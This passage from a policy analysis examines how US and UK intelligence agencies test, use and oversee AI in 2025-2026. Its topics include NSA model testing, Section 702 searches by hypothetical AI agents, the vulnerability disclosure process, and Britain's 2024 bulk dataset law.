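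There are still good reasons to involve the NSA. Its hackers know techniques that don't appear in any public test, and they can try a model against realistic copies of military or foreign networks. Keeping the tests secret also stops developers from training their models on the questions and foreign governments from learning exactly which abilities worry the United States.

Because of this secrecy, a developer can't check whether the NSA treated it fairly. Suppose the benchmark has 100 tasks and the threshold is 60. One company's model solves 62 and a rival's solves 58, so only the first is covered. If the director had lowered the threshold from 65 to 60 the week before, neither company would necessarily know. Cooley contrasted this secrecy with the public criteria in the EU's AI Act. Under that law, a model is presumed to pose a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic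 operations. A developer can calculate this number itself, but it measures the computing used to train a model and is a poor guide to how well the model can hack.

The NSA also has its own uses for the models it tests, because its hacking unit, Tailored Access Operations, would want a model that passes a hacking benchmark. Trump asked for the framework to contain "use, and nondisclosure requirements" for models that companies share, so it may forbid the NSA from using a model it received for testing to break into foreign networks. The administration hasn't published the framework, so outsiders can't check whether it does.

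### Two models withdrawn and one delayed

On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology, to two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and its public version, Claude Fable 5. The government banned foreigners from using Fable 5, according to the Brennan Center (2026), which called the episode chaotic. Anthropic withdrew both models for everyone, including Americans, probably because a company can't easily check each user's nationality. The models returned on 1 July.

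OpenAI had planned an open launch of its next model, GPT-5.6, for 26 June, but instead gave it to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that this was "at the request of the US government", as the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* recounts. OpenAI complied but did not want such vetting to become the usual way of releasing models, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch.

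By then Axios' *AI+ Government* was already describing a "shadow AI policy", in which officials dealt with one company at a time without setting out the rules. The framework might have supplied some rules, but officials did not publish it after reportedly finishing it in early August. Several senators wrote to ask for details, and The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing to release information about it.

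### Is this a licensing system?

White House spokeswoman Liz Huston called the order a "common-sense approach of collaborating with industry". The text supports that description, since a developer can ignore the framework without breaking any rule in the order. In *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis for Lawfare, Conner (2026) nevertheless calls the result a de facto licensing system, where companies need approval in practice although no law requires it.

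| Feature of a licensing system | The order of 2 June | June and July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers need approval before release | No, they may choose to take part | OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 for at least 12 days |
| Officials can take a model off the market | Not mentioned | Anthropic withdrew two models for 19 days |
| Developers know the standards | No, the benchmark is classified | No public standards for either decision |
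| Developers can challenge a decision | The order creates no right to sue | No public challenge to either decision |

Adam Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, argues that no official had to threaten OpenAI, because it had seen the government force Anthropic's best products off the market two weeks earlier. It had also seen the Pentagon designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over contract terms. A request from a government that has recently used such powers is hard to refuse. Conner's think tank leans left, but an analyst on the right reached the same conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) repeats a prediction, made when Trump signed the order, that voluntary testing would really mean mandatory approval in advance.

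Two cases are not much evidence for a system, though, and Anthropic's may have a different explanation. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that officials may have been continuing their feud with the company rather than acting on serious fear of the model. If so, a developer on good terms with the administration had less to fear. The OpenAI case is therefore more important, because OpenAI had no comparable quarrel with the government and still changed its launch.

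Conner therefore gives the better account of June. His description is less certain to apply now, because the administration has not said which models it has reviewed since July or whether it asked any developer to wait. The official account would be much more convincing if a company released a covered frontier model without waiting for the government and faced no consequences.

Some critics want the government to keep a role. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, argues that the order contained most of what a workable system needs and that Trump's mistake was to make it voluntary. Conner accepts that a president may sometimes have to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, but he wants Congress to write that power into law, with compulsory disclosure and a right to go to court. Without such limits, he warns, a president could secretly let the Republican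 National Committee use a new model before an election as a "trusted partner" and shut out the Democrats. That example is hypothetical, but nothing in the published text would prevent it. An open licensing law could restrict companies more than the present arrangement does and still treat them more fairly.

### Fixing a flaw or keeping it

The order also draws the NSA further into its old conflict over whether to report flaws in common software to the manufacturer or keep them secret and exploit them. The 2017 WannaCry attack showed the risk of keeping flaws secret, because the attackers used a stolen NSA tool that exploited one in Windows.

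Since one agency can't be trusted to weigh this alone, the government uses an interagency procedure called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. The White House published the current rules in November 2017. An agency that finds a flaw unknown to the public submits it with a recommendation to disclose it or keep it secret. Other agencies have five working days to agree or object. If they object and the agencies can't settle the matter, it goes to a review board with members from ten departments and agencies, including the CIA, Commerce, Treasury and Homeland Security. The board votes if it can't reach a consensus. If officials decide to disclose a flaw, they should normally tell the manufacturer within seven working days. Each year, they reconsider every flaw they have kept secret.

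The board is meant to ask how many people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much damage it could do and how valuable the flaw is for intelligence. Suppose the NSA can enter a foreign ministry's network through a flaw in a brand of router. If only that ministry and a few other foreign offices own the router, the case for keeping the flaw secret is strong. If American hospitals use it too, the board ought to disclose the flaw, even though the NSA will lose its access.

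One weakness of the process is that the NSA, the agency with the most to gain from secrecy, runs the secretariat. Another is that flaws covered by an agreement with a foreign partner or a commercial seller can escape review. ODNI reported that the government disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 financial year, but it did not report how many the government kept secret, so outsiders cannot judge how the board usually decides.

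AI will also find far more flaws than the process was designed to handle. If a model found 600 serious flaws in a month, the board would need 100 hours to spend ten minutes on each. Officials would probably adopt a general rule instead, such as disclosing every flaw unless an agency makes a special request. That rule would favour defence. They could also let agencies keep flaws by default, which would favour offence, and the public might not learn which rule they had chosen.

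Trump's order creates another route for fixing flaws by telling the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with the NSA, CISA and willing companies. The clearinghouse would coordinate the search for flaws, confirm them and decide which to repair first. This could do a lot of good, since several companies may otherwise waste time on the same flaw. But the NSA could also learn of flaws before they are repaired. If a repair takes 45 days, the agency's hackers could use the flaw against somebody else during that time, and companies that suspect this may be slower to report flaws.

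### The encryption warning of December 2026

In late 2026 the NSA faced this conflict over a much larger flaw. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. Anthropic (2026) published the two companies' joint statement on 5 December. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government first and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when".

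Such a discovery could be very valuable to the NSA, whose main work is reading foreign communications, and equally valuable to China. On 2 December the NSA advised the operators and suppliers of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. These methods use different mathematics and should withstand a future quantum computer, which could break much of today's encryption. The NSA referred to "a significant threat" and warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted material to read later (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). A foreign service that recorded an embassy's messages in 2026 could read them in 2030 if it had learned to break the old encryption by then, even if the embassy switched to a new method in 2027.

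The public received a confusing series of messages that week. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, traced them day by day:

- On Monday Anthropic published a theoretical attack on some of the new post-quantum methods. It was a separate discovery, and independent cryptographers said the attack wasn't practical.
- On Wednesday the NSA issued its warning about the old methods, and eight technology companies backed it.
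- The same day the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office said there was no "immediate and widespread threat".
- On Saturday the companies and the administration released coordinated statements to calm people down, after Bitcoin had fallen sharply.

Within three days, people heard that the old encryption had a weakness and that its replacement might have one too. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed and told people to assume that the problem affected RSA and elliptic curve cryptography, which are both widely used. But Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, reported that neither the companies nor the government had named the affected standards or said whether the discoveries only weaken the encryption or break it completely. Johnson also reported that the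 NSA had announced no plan to abandon ML-KEM, one of the newer methods that Anthropic had examined.

Officials had a good reason to give a warning without the details. A company can send out a fix for a faulty program in days, but no single manufacturer can replace a mathematical method used in millions of products, so publishing the weakness now would help attackers long before most users had switched. Anthropic and OpenAI themselves don't expect to finish switching until the first half of 2027. Otto (2026) concluded in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that organisations should be ready to change methods again, because researchers expect the attacks to improve.

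The warning is evidence that the government put defence ahead of keeping a secret. The NSA published its advice, so foreign governments could also stop relying on encryption that the agency might have learned to break. However, the NSA's choice was constrained. Two companies had made the discovery independently, which suggested that a Chinese laboratory could too, and either company could have published even if the NSA had asked for silence. A weakness found only by the NSA's own staff would be a harder test of the government's priorities, but the public would probably never hear of it.

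A warning also doesn't stop the NSA from using the weakness. Some foreign ministries will take years to replace their equipment, and their messages may stay readable until they do. How long the agency knew before it gave the warning also matters. The companies say they reported the weaknesses promptly, but they are withholding the exact dates of discovery. The NSA acted quickly if it learned of them in November, but if it learned in July, it had several months to exploit them before telling anyone else. Officials also haven't said whether the matter went through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process.

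### A smaller ODNI and a larger job for its director

Clayton released his own statement on the day the companies spoke. He holds two posts, and it wasn't obvious in which capacity he was speaking.

He has led ODNI since August. Two people had already claimed to have cut its staff. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then its director, announced that she would reduce the staff by more than 40% within weeks and save over $700 million a year. Bill Pulte, better known as a housing finance regulator, later claimed cuts as well. The claims are hard to check, partly because many of ODNI's staff are on loan from other agencies. If the office returned 300 borrowed analysts to the CIA and NSA, its staff would shrink by 300, but the government would still be paying them.

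Clayton, a lawyer, previously chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, and served as the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan. By early October, President Trump had told Axios that Clayton would be a good choice to run AI policy (Lotz and Curi, 2026, *Trump expected to tap DNI Jay Clayton as new AI czar*). Trump announced the appointment on 4 October. According to NPR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026), Clayton would lead a "Super Intelligence Force", named after the president's preferred term for AI. It would coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and the operators of critical infrastructure.

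*US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described the new job as leading broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy, which is very different from an intelligence director's usual work. Clayton also inherited the White House Accord, a set of voluntary safety promises that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had signed on 29 September (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). He reminded the companies of those promises during the encryption scare.

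### One person in both posts

The best argument for combining the posts is that some of the most important facts about AI are secret. An ordinary White House adviser would have to ask the intelligence agencies what Chinese developers can do or which American laboratories foreign spies have infiltrated, but Clayton already receives that information. When a company reports a dangerous discovery, he can bring its executives together with the NSA's experts without first arguing about who is in charge.

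His background also suits the job in one respect, because he supervised powerful companies under existing law at the Securities and Exchange Commission. *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) reports that his task force is taking a similar approach to AI. People in Washington gave him mostly positive reviews after his first two weeks, though that was too early to say much about results.

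The encryption scare was a better test, and the result was mixed. The coordinated statements on Saturday were clear and calm, but they came after several days of contradictory warnings, which the task force had not prevented. Clayton had led it for two months by then.

The arrangement also weakens the separation between intelligence and policy. Intelligence officers are supposed to tell policymakers what is happening and leave the decision to them. Suppose Clayton persuades the president to tighten export controls on AI, and a year later an analyst finds that the controls have mainly helped Chinese companies win customers. Her report would go to Clayton, who recommended the controls. Analysts who know their director's policy may soften their conclusions without anyone asking them to, which is why the intelligence community's own standards forbid political influence on analysis.

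Clayton's interests also conflict when a company finds a flaw. As head of AI policy, he should want users to learn about it quickly, but as head of the intelligence community, he leads agencies that might want to exploit it. The president would normally hear those arguments from different people. Because Clayton holds both roles, he may settle the disagreement before it reaches the president.

The domestic part of the job raises another difficulty, because a religious group or civil liberties organisation that wants to discuss AI with the government must now deal with the head of its intelligence agencies. Although most such meetings will be harmless, some groups may prefer not to tell an intelligence chief about their plans and members, because the NSA kept a watch list of American protesters within living memory.

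The arguments about accountability are more evenly balanced. White House advisers often avoid testifying to Congress, whereas the Senate confirmed Clayton as director of national intelligence and its committees can call him to a hearing. But the intelligence committees do much of their work in secret, and they don't usually deal with consumer protection or competition between AI companies.

The case against Clayton holding both posts is stronger for anything longer than a short emergency. He could share secret intelligence with a separate AI adviser who had the right clearance, which would keep most of the advantages of combining the jobs. He will also have less time for ODNI just when its reduced staff must coordinate the AI work of eighteen organisations. While he holds both posts, he could at least leave the final approval of intelligence reports on AI to his deputy, and tell Congress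 whenever he takes part in a decision to keep a flaw secret.

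## American oversight bodies in 2025 and 2026

The congressional intelligence committees, the inspectors general, the surveillance court and the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board can each examine part of what the agencies do with AI. The committees, inspectors general and court still have most of their legal powers, but the board lost all but one of its members at the start of 2025. Section 702, the surveillance law that gives the court much of its work, expired in June 2026, although collection under it continues.

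### The committees and the inspectors general

By law, the agencies must keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed". The committees can call officials to hearings, ask for documents and issue subpoenas. They also write the yearly intelligence authorisation bill, which can require agencies to act. But each committee has only a few dozen staff to oversee all intelligence work, from satellites to covert action, and Congress closed its own technology advisory office in 1995. A staff member can ask the NSA for a model's test results but would normally have to rely on the agency's own tests.

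In December 2025, Congress passed the intelligence authorisation act for the 2026 financial year as part of the annual defence act. The intelligence provisions require the NSA to write a guide to protecting advanced AI from theft, and the agencies to adopt common policies for buying, testing and sharing AI. The defence provisions require the Pentagon to form a team to assess the AI models it uses. These requirements should produce records that congressional committees can request, but they leave the testing to the agencies.

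Inspectors general can look more closely because they can read an agency's files and interview its staff. The CIA's director can stop an audit to protect vital national security interests, but must tell the intelligence committees why. In December 2024 the Justice Department's inspector general published an audit of the FBI's efforts to introduce AI, which found that the bureau struggled to hire specialists and modernise its computer systems. The audit was mainly about adoption. An inspector general would need different skills to find out how often a model is wrong about people.

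In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the one at the Defense Department, whose office had audited Trailblazer. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone. Inspectors general who think they could be fired for an unwelcome report have a reason to choose safer subjects.

### What the surveillance court can order

The surveillance court has the strongest powers of the four. According to ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), the government must tell the court whenever it identifies a breach of the Section 702 rules. The judges can hold hearings, require the agencies to fix a problem, and limit or end the agencies' authority to collect.

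The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court sometimes refuses requests. In January 2025 it denied the FBI permission to use a classified surveillance technique because the bureau had not shown probable cause. In February it rejected the first application to use Section 702 against drug trafficking because the judges wanted the NSA's and CIA's rules to state explicitly the stricter test for information about Americans. It approved a revised version in April.

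Both refusals concerned legal documents, which judges are well equipped to assess. A fault in an AI model would show up in its results, and the court would depend on the agencies to notice and report it. The judges can appoint outside experts in communications technology, and since 2024 can appoint more than one per case, but this helps only if they know a case involves AI. The court also has no say over AI that doesn't use data collected under the surveillance law, such as a CIA model that summarises reports from human agents.

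### A privacy board without a quorum

The privacy board can read classified documents and publish its findings, as it did on the phone-records programme, but it can't order an agency to change anything. In January 2025 Trump removed two of its Democratic members, Travis LeBlanc and the computer scientist Edward Felten. The chair then left as planned, and only one member, a Republican, remained. The Record reported that without a quorum the board could not open or close projects, though its staff could continue work the board had already approved.

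The board did publish a report in September 2025, finding that the agencies had updated their privacy rules for signals intelligence as a 2022 executive order required. An investigation of AI search tools would probably count as a new project, which the remaining member could not have started alone.

LeBlanc and Felten sued, and in May 2025 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) ruled that the president could remove them only for cause. On 1 July the D.C. Circuit (2025) suspended that ruling. Two of the three judges, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, later formed the majority against Anthropic. Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025) reported in October that the appeal would wait for a Supreme Court case about the Federal Trade Commission.

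The Supreme Court decided that case on 29 June 2026. It ruled six to three that Congress cannot stop a president from dismissing the commission's members without cause, and it overruled a 1935 precedent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The privacy board's case was apparently still undecided in mid-November, when James (2026) urged the judges to protect the board's independence in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*.

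The board's members can argue that they only investigate and advise, whereas the trade commission can take companies to court. But the commission's law listed the grounds for removal. MLex's *US DOJ tells appeals court Congress did not grant PCLOB members removal* (2025) reported the Justice Department's argument that the board's law contains no clear protection against removal. If the judges agree, they could rule for Trump without deciding the constitutional question.

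Even a victory would not restore the board's quorum of three. Felten's right to stay on ended in January 2026 at the latest, so only LeBlanc, whose term runs until January 2028, could rejoin the remaining Republican. The board therefore needs new members, whom the president must nominate and the Senate confirm.

### Section 702 after its expiry

Under Section 702, which Congress passed in 2008, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence describe the kinds of information they want and the rules the agencies will follow. The surveillance court approves these for up to a year. The NSA and FBI then choose the targets, who must be foreigners believed to be abroad and likely to have foreign intelligence, and American companies have to hand over the targets' communications. An ordinary foreign intelligence wiretap, by contrast, requires a separate court order for each target.

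The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets under Section 702 in 2025, compared with 606 under individual orders. The government claims that this collection supports over 60% of the president's daily briefing, according to *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026). When an American writes to a target, the agencies collect that message too and can later search for it using the American's name or email address.

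The dispute over renewing Section 702 was mainly about those searches. Congress missed its deadline of 20 April 2026 and extended the law twice, the second time after the Senate declined to take up a three-year renewal passed by the House (The Washington Times, 2026). Trump then chose Bill Pulte to lead ODNI temporarily, and Democratic support for renewal collapsed. Jay Clayton's nomination did not settle the dispute, and some Democrats said that "nothing has changed" in their demands (Roll Call, *Jay Clayton heads toward DNI confirmation vote*, 2026).

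Section 702 expired on 12 June, but orders already in force remain valid until their own end dates, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026). The FISA court had reportedly approved another year of collection in March. Companies must still obey existing orders and remain protected from lawsuits for doing so. If a company refuses, the court can compel it to comply, and in 2008 the court held that it kept this power after an earlier surveillance law expired.

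*Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that collection can continue until 17 March 2027. Jim Himes and Mark Warner, the top Democrats on the two intelligence committees, want to renew the law before the new Congress meets in January. Senator Ron Wyden opposes renewal without major reforms. He and other privacy advocates have long wanted agencies to get a warrant before searching the collected data for information about an American.

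If Congress lets Section 702 expire, the government will generally need an individual order for each target. For it to keep all of its 2025 targets, the surveillance court would have to approve nearly 600 times as many people as it did that year, which is hardly possible. The chairmen of the Senate's intelligence and judiciary committees have asked the administration to draft an executive order to fill the gap if necessary. Such an order would probably rely on collection outside the United States, which the court mostly doesn't supervise. Ending Section 702 could therefore protect some people's messages but leave the court less able to see what the agencies do.

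### Searches for Americans

| Year | Section 702 targets | FBI: American search terms | NSA, CIA and National Counterterrorism Center: American search terms | NSA: metadata searches for Americans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 268,590 | 57,094 | 3,755 | 8,358 |
| 2024 | 291,824 | 5,518 | 7,845 | 6,444 |
| 2025 | 349,823 | 7,413 | 7,724 | 8,328 |

The FBI's figures cover years ending in November. Metadata here means information such as who contacted whom and when, but not the message's content.

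The FBI used nearly three million search terms for Americans in 2021, The Record reported. The number has fallen sharply since then, partly because FBI staff must now write down why they want to search for an American and get approval from a supervisor or lawyer first. The Justice Department must audit each of these searches within 180 days. The number rose 34% in 2025, which ODNI called a slight increase.

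These figures are also a poor guide to the number of searches. Except for the NSA's metadata searches, the agencies count each search term only once, so if a CIA analyst searches for one American's email address a thousand times, the official figure rises by one. Nobody can work out from the table how many Americans the agencies looked for, because one person may have a name, two phone numbers and several email addresses.

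### One question, 5,000 searches

EPIC (2026) says that the government wants to use AI on information about Americans obtained under Section 702 and from data brokers. It is not publicly known whether an AI agent has searched Section 702 data, so the following example is hypothetical.

An analyst asks an AI agent which American companies a foreign hacking group has tried to break into. The agent searches for 500 terms, 40 of which belong to Americans, in each of ten time periods. It runs these 5,000 searches in a few minutes and returns one paragraph.

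| Where the agent searches | What the agency counts | Added to the official figure |
|---|---|---|
| CIA data | Each American term once | 40 |
| NSA message contents | Each American term its lawyers approved | 40 |
| NSA metadata | Every search for an American term | 400 |
| FBI data, as one batch | Every term in a batch that includes an American | 500 |

The FBI's batch tool runs many searches at once for a common reason, and a lawyer must approve each batch. Congress's reporting rules for the tool also cover any "successor tool". An AI agent could qualify as one, but the bureau might instead treat the agent as an ordinary user, in which case the count would be 40.

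The question of what counts as a search has already come up with ordinary software. In October 2025 the Justice Department's inspector general described an FBI tool that let staff filter a foreign target's messages by the people the target had communicated with. Staff had not treated filtering for an American as a search, so they did not record a reason or ask for approval. Justice Department lawyers concluded that it was a search. An AI agent that reads a target's whole mailbox and picks out an American's messages would raise the same question, even if nobody typed the American's name.

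The rules on justifying a search assume that a person decides to run it, and that person must intend to find foreign intelligence and have a specific factual basis for expecting to find it. In the example, the analyst had a good reason for the question but may never have seen the 40 American search terms. The agent could write a plausible reason for each one, and a supervisor might approve all 40 in a minute. A safer design would make the agent stop before searching for each new American and show the analyst the evidence that led to that person.

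Suppose the agent confuses an innocent engineer in Ohio with a suspected hacker of the same name. At the FBI, the Justice Department's audit would probably be the first outside check to find the mistake, up to six months later. At the NSA, a lawyer would have to approve the engineer's email address before the agent could use it to search message contents, and the Justice Department would review that approval afterwards. The surveillance court and the committees would hear about the mistake only if somebody identified it as a breach.

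Wrongly labelling the engineer a foreigner would be a harder mistake to find, because an auditor who checked only the searches for Americans would not see that search. An inspector general could look for such cases by sampling the agent's other 460 terms. The privacy board would also have been well suited to that review, but it can't start one without a quorum.

Auditors may also struggle with the volume of searches. At ten minutes a term, reviewing the FBI's 7,413 search terms about Americans for 2025 would take about 1,235 hours, less than one person's working year. If AI agents answered 100 questions a day and used 40 such terms for each, they would use 4,000 terms a day and pass the 2025 total on the second day.

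A warrant requirement would be a much firmer limit, because a judge would have to consider each American's case. Courts disagree about whether the Constitution already requires a warrant. According to Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April and the path for reauthorization*, a federal appeals court's 2019 opinion and a New York judge's 2024 ruling support requiring agencies to have a warrant or a recognised exception, but the surveillance court has rejected that requirement.

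### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and former White House lawyer, argues in *The Double Black Box* (2025) that AI makes national security decisions harder to check. Secrecy already hides these decisions from most people, and with AI, even the officials who use a model may not understand how it reached its answer.

Secrecy and the opacity of AI models each make the other harder to overcome. Outsiders can partly make up for a model's opacity by testing it, comparing results and collecting complaints from people it has harmed, but secrecy prevents this when the model is classified. Overseers can partly make up for secrecy by questioning the official who made the decision, but if that official relied on a model, even an overseer with every necessary clearance may not get a full explanation.

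Deeks wants Congress to regulate the riskiest uses of AI somewhat like covert action, which the president must approve in writing and report to the intelligence committees. She also sees agency lawyers and inspectors general as checks, along with less traditional ones such as technology companies and foreign allies.

Treating high-risk AI like covert action would make a senior official responsible before anything went wrong. But a covert action is usually a separate operation with a beginning and an end, while an AI model may be part of software that thousands of analysts use every day. If Congress defined high-risk AI broadly, the president would sign approvals without reading them. If it defined the term narrowly, an agency could avoid the requirement by describing its search agent as an office tool. Secret notice to a committee also has limits, as the committees knew about the phone-records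 programme for years before the public did.

The other checks she describes also have weaknesses. Lawyers and inspectors general can lose their jobs, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows what can happen to a company that sets limits. Allies may refuse to share intelligence if they distrust an American model, but they will mainly protect their own citizens.

Deeks's argument is also stronger for judgments, such as whether a foreign leader is likely to start a war, than for searches, because nobody can fully explain why a model reached a particular judgment. A search agent can keep an exact record of every term it used and every message it opened, which may be more than an analyst could remember. For searches, the agencies could remove much of the second layer by keeping those records and letting overseers read them.

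### Whether existing law is enough

Many officials would say that new rules are unnecessary because the existing ones already apply to AI. A search of Section 702 data must be reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence, whether an analyst or a program runs it. The limits on sharing Americans' names and the standards for written analysis also apply in both cases. ODNI describes current oversight as "rigorous and multi-layered", and the surveillance court has shown that it will refuse a request.

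They can also argue that delay is dangerous. If hackers need half an hour to spread through a hospital's network, an agent that waits until morning for a lawyer's approval will act too late to stop them. China's intelligence services do not have to satisfy an independent court or a critical legislature, and an American agency that spends months reviewing every use of a model may end up working with an outdated one.

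The FBI's figures give this argument only limited support. Staff made 3,486 searches with the batch tool in 2025 and never used the emergency exception that lets them search before getting approval, which suggests lawyers usually answered quickly enough. Staff may also have given up on some useful searches, since ODNI attributed part of the fall in the FBI's numbers to individual caution.

Existing law probably covers most of what an AI agent would do with Section 702 data, but it is less clear whether current audits would catch its mistakes. A test could settle that better than further legal argument. An inspector general could take 1,000 searches by agents and 1,000 by analysts working on similar questions, including searches not labelled as searches for Americans. Reviewers would check whether each search had a good reason and concerned the right person, without knowing whether an agent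 or an analyst had run it. They would then compare the mistakes they found with those the normal audits had caught.

If the agents made 50 mistakes and the normal audits had caught 45, officials would have a good case for leaving the law alone, but if the audits had caught only five, Deeks would have strong evidence that AI needs its own checks. The inspector general should also record how long each approval took and how often intelligence arrived too late to use, because a safeguard that adds ten minutes is much easier to defend than one that adds a week. The office could publish these totals without naming a target.

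## Britain: a new data law and a technical review panel

The main change for Britain's intelligence agencies was a law Parliament passed in 2024, which made it easier for them to keep certain large collections of personal information, partly so that they could train AI on them. A judge must still approve each collection or the category it belongs to. The agencies do not appear to have announced a reorganisation around AI like those at the CIA and the NSA.

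### Three agencies and a cyber centre

MI5 deals with threats inside the United Kingdom, MI6 runs agents abroad, and GCHQ, like the NSA, collects signals intelligence. In October 2016 GCHQ opened the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which has its own chief executive and advises companies and the public. Both agencies keep cyber attack and defence in one organisation, but the NCSC has worked publicly from the start.

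GCHQ has to choose between reporting a software flaw and exploiting it. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) oversees how it makes that choice, according to IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025). IPCO is an independent watchdog led by a retired judge, Sir Brian Leveson. In the United States, the NSA itself runs the secretariat for the equivalent process.

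The government announced a Laboratory for AI Security Research in November 2024, with initial funding of £8.22 million. GCHQ and the NCSC work there with universities and other departments to study how attackers might use AI or tamper with it. The AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, is also a partner. It is part of the science department, although GCHQ's director sat on the advisory board of the taskforce it grew out of. Britain has therefore left the testing of commercial models mainly to civilians, whereas President Trump gave the NSA a central role.

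Blaise Metreweli, who had run MI6's technology branch, became the agency's chief in October 2025. In December 2026 she warned of "a period of broad, complex cyber disruption ahead", as CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement* (2026) reported.

The fullest public account of how the agencies use AI comes from David Anderson, a barrister and member of the House of Lords whom the government asked to review surveillance law. Anderson (2023), in *Independent review of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, wrote that the agencies had used machine learning for many years to translate languages, turn images into text and pick out interesting items from huge datasets. Until then, the tools had sorted material for staff, who made the decisions. GCHQ's researchers had built a model that searches for a word in English and a foreign language at once, so analysts can sort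 documents in languages they don't read. MI5's analysts had labelled pictures to train a model that detects firearms.

### Why training data needed a warrant

GCHQ built its search model from bulk personal datasets, which are collections of information about many people, most of whom are of no interest to the agencies and unlikely ever to be. DLA Piper's *Changes to UK surveillance and communications law* (2024) gives the electoral register and telephone directories as examples. The agencies had relied on such collections for more than a century before Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee first made this public in March 2015.

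The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 brought the practice under detailed legal control. An agency needs a warrant to keep and examine a dataset, though the Act does not restrict how the agency acquires it. A government minister, the secretary of state, must issue the warrant, and a Judicial Commissioner, one of the senior judges who work with IPCO, must approve it. Officials call this the double lock. Parliament applied it even to datasets anyone could download.

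By 2023 the agencies wanted a lighter system for public data. Anderson and his two assistants spent long periods inside all three agencies and found the warrant process cumbersome, especially at MI5, where the median time from identifying a dataset to getting a judge's approval for a new warrant was over three months. For AI, the preparation was often the difficulty, because a standard set of training text may contain billions of web pages and staff had to look for private or sensitive information in it before they could apply. Companies working with the agencies could use the same text immediately. Data scientists, whom the agencies struggle to recruit, were baffled that they had to wait months for it.

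The agencies told Anderson that the double lock was "reasonably efficient", and ministers and judges were not the main cause of the delay. MI5 hoped to halve the time by simplifying its own administration, but better management could not have removed all of the delay, because the law required the search for sensitive information and much of the record-keeping. Anderson checked many of the agencies' examples with the staff involved, but he could describe them only in general terms, so readers cannot judge how badly any particular model was affected.

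### What Anderson proposed and Parliament passed

The agencies proposed a separate category for data in which people have a low or no reasonable expectation of privacy. Officials would consider the nature of the data, whether people had made it public themselves, whether an editor or other professional had controlled its publication, how widely known it was, and whether others were already using it. News articles, academic papers and company registers would usually qualify. MI5 and MI6 estimated that about 20% of their existing datasets would qualify, and GCHQ about 8%.

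In early discussions, meeting any one of these tests might have been enough. Anderson pointed out that sensitive records dumped by a hacker in an obscure corner of the internet could then have passed just because they were publicly available, even though the people in them had never agreed to their release and hardly anyone would know they were there. He thought officials should weigh all the factors together.

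He also rejected the agencies' wish to approve these datasets on their own, because an agency will always have an interest in placing a dataset in the category with looser rules. He wanted a Judicial Commissioner to check each decision in advance. To save time, the secretary of state and a judge could approve whole classes of data, and the agencies could then add datasets to those classes without asking again.

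Parliament passed the *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024* in April of that year, and most of it came into force on 14 October. According to Inside Privacy's *Changes to the UK investigatory powers regime receive royal assent*, the head of the agency now authorises these datasets, subject to a Judicial Commissioner's approval. The Act kept the judicial approval Anderson had recommended but dropped his proposal that the secretary of state approve the classes, which was meant to make a politician responsible for them. Parliament therefore has nobody outside the agencies to hold to account for how broadly they draw a category.

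The Act also extended the length of ordinary dataset warrants from six months to twelve. Anderson had supported this partly because neither a minister nor a judge had ever refused to renew one. That record could mean that the agencies apply only when they have a good case, or that the reviewers are not very demanding.

The Act is stricter than the old law in one respect. The agencies sometimes search datasets held by other organisations, which the 2016 Act did not cover. Since *The Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2025* took effect on 25 April 2025, they have needed a double-locked warrant for these searches.

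### One dataset under both sets of rules

Suppose GCHQ wants to train a translation model on two million Persian-language news articles from public websites. The articles name thousands of people, almost none of whom are of interest to GCHQ.

| Step | 2016 rules | 2024 rules for low-privacy data |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the contents | Search for health records and other private or sensitive information, often by hand | Assess the dataset from what is publicly known about it, with samples if necessary |
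| Authorisation | Secretary of state | Head of GCHQ, or an official acting for the head |
| Judge's role | Approves a warrant for this dataset or its class | Approves this dataset, unless it fits a category a judge has already approved |
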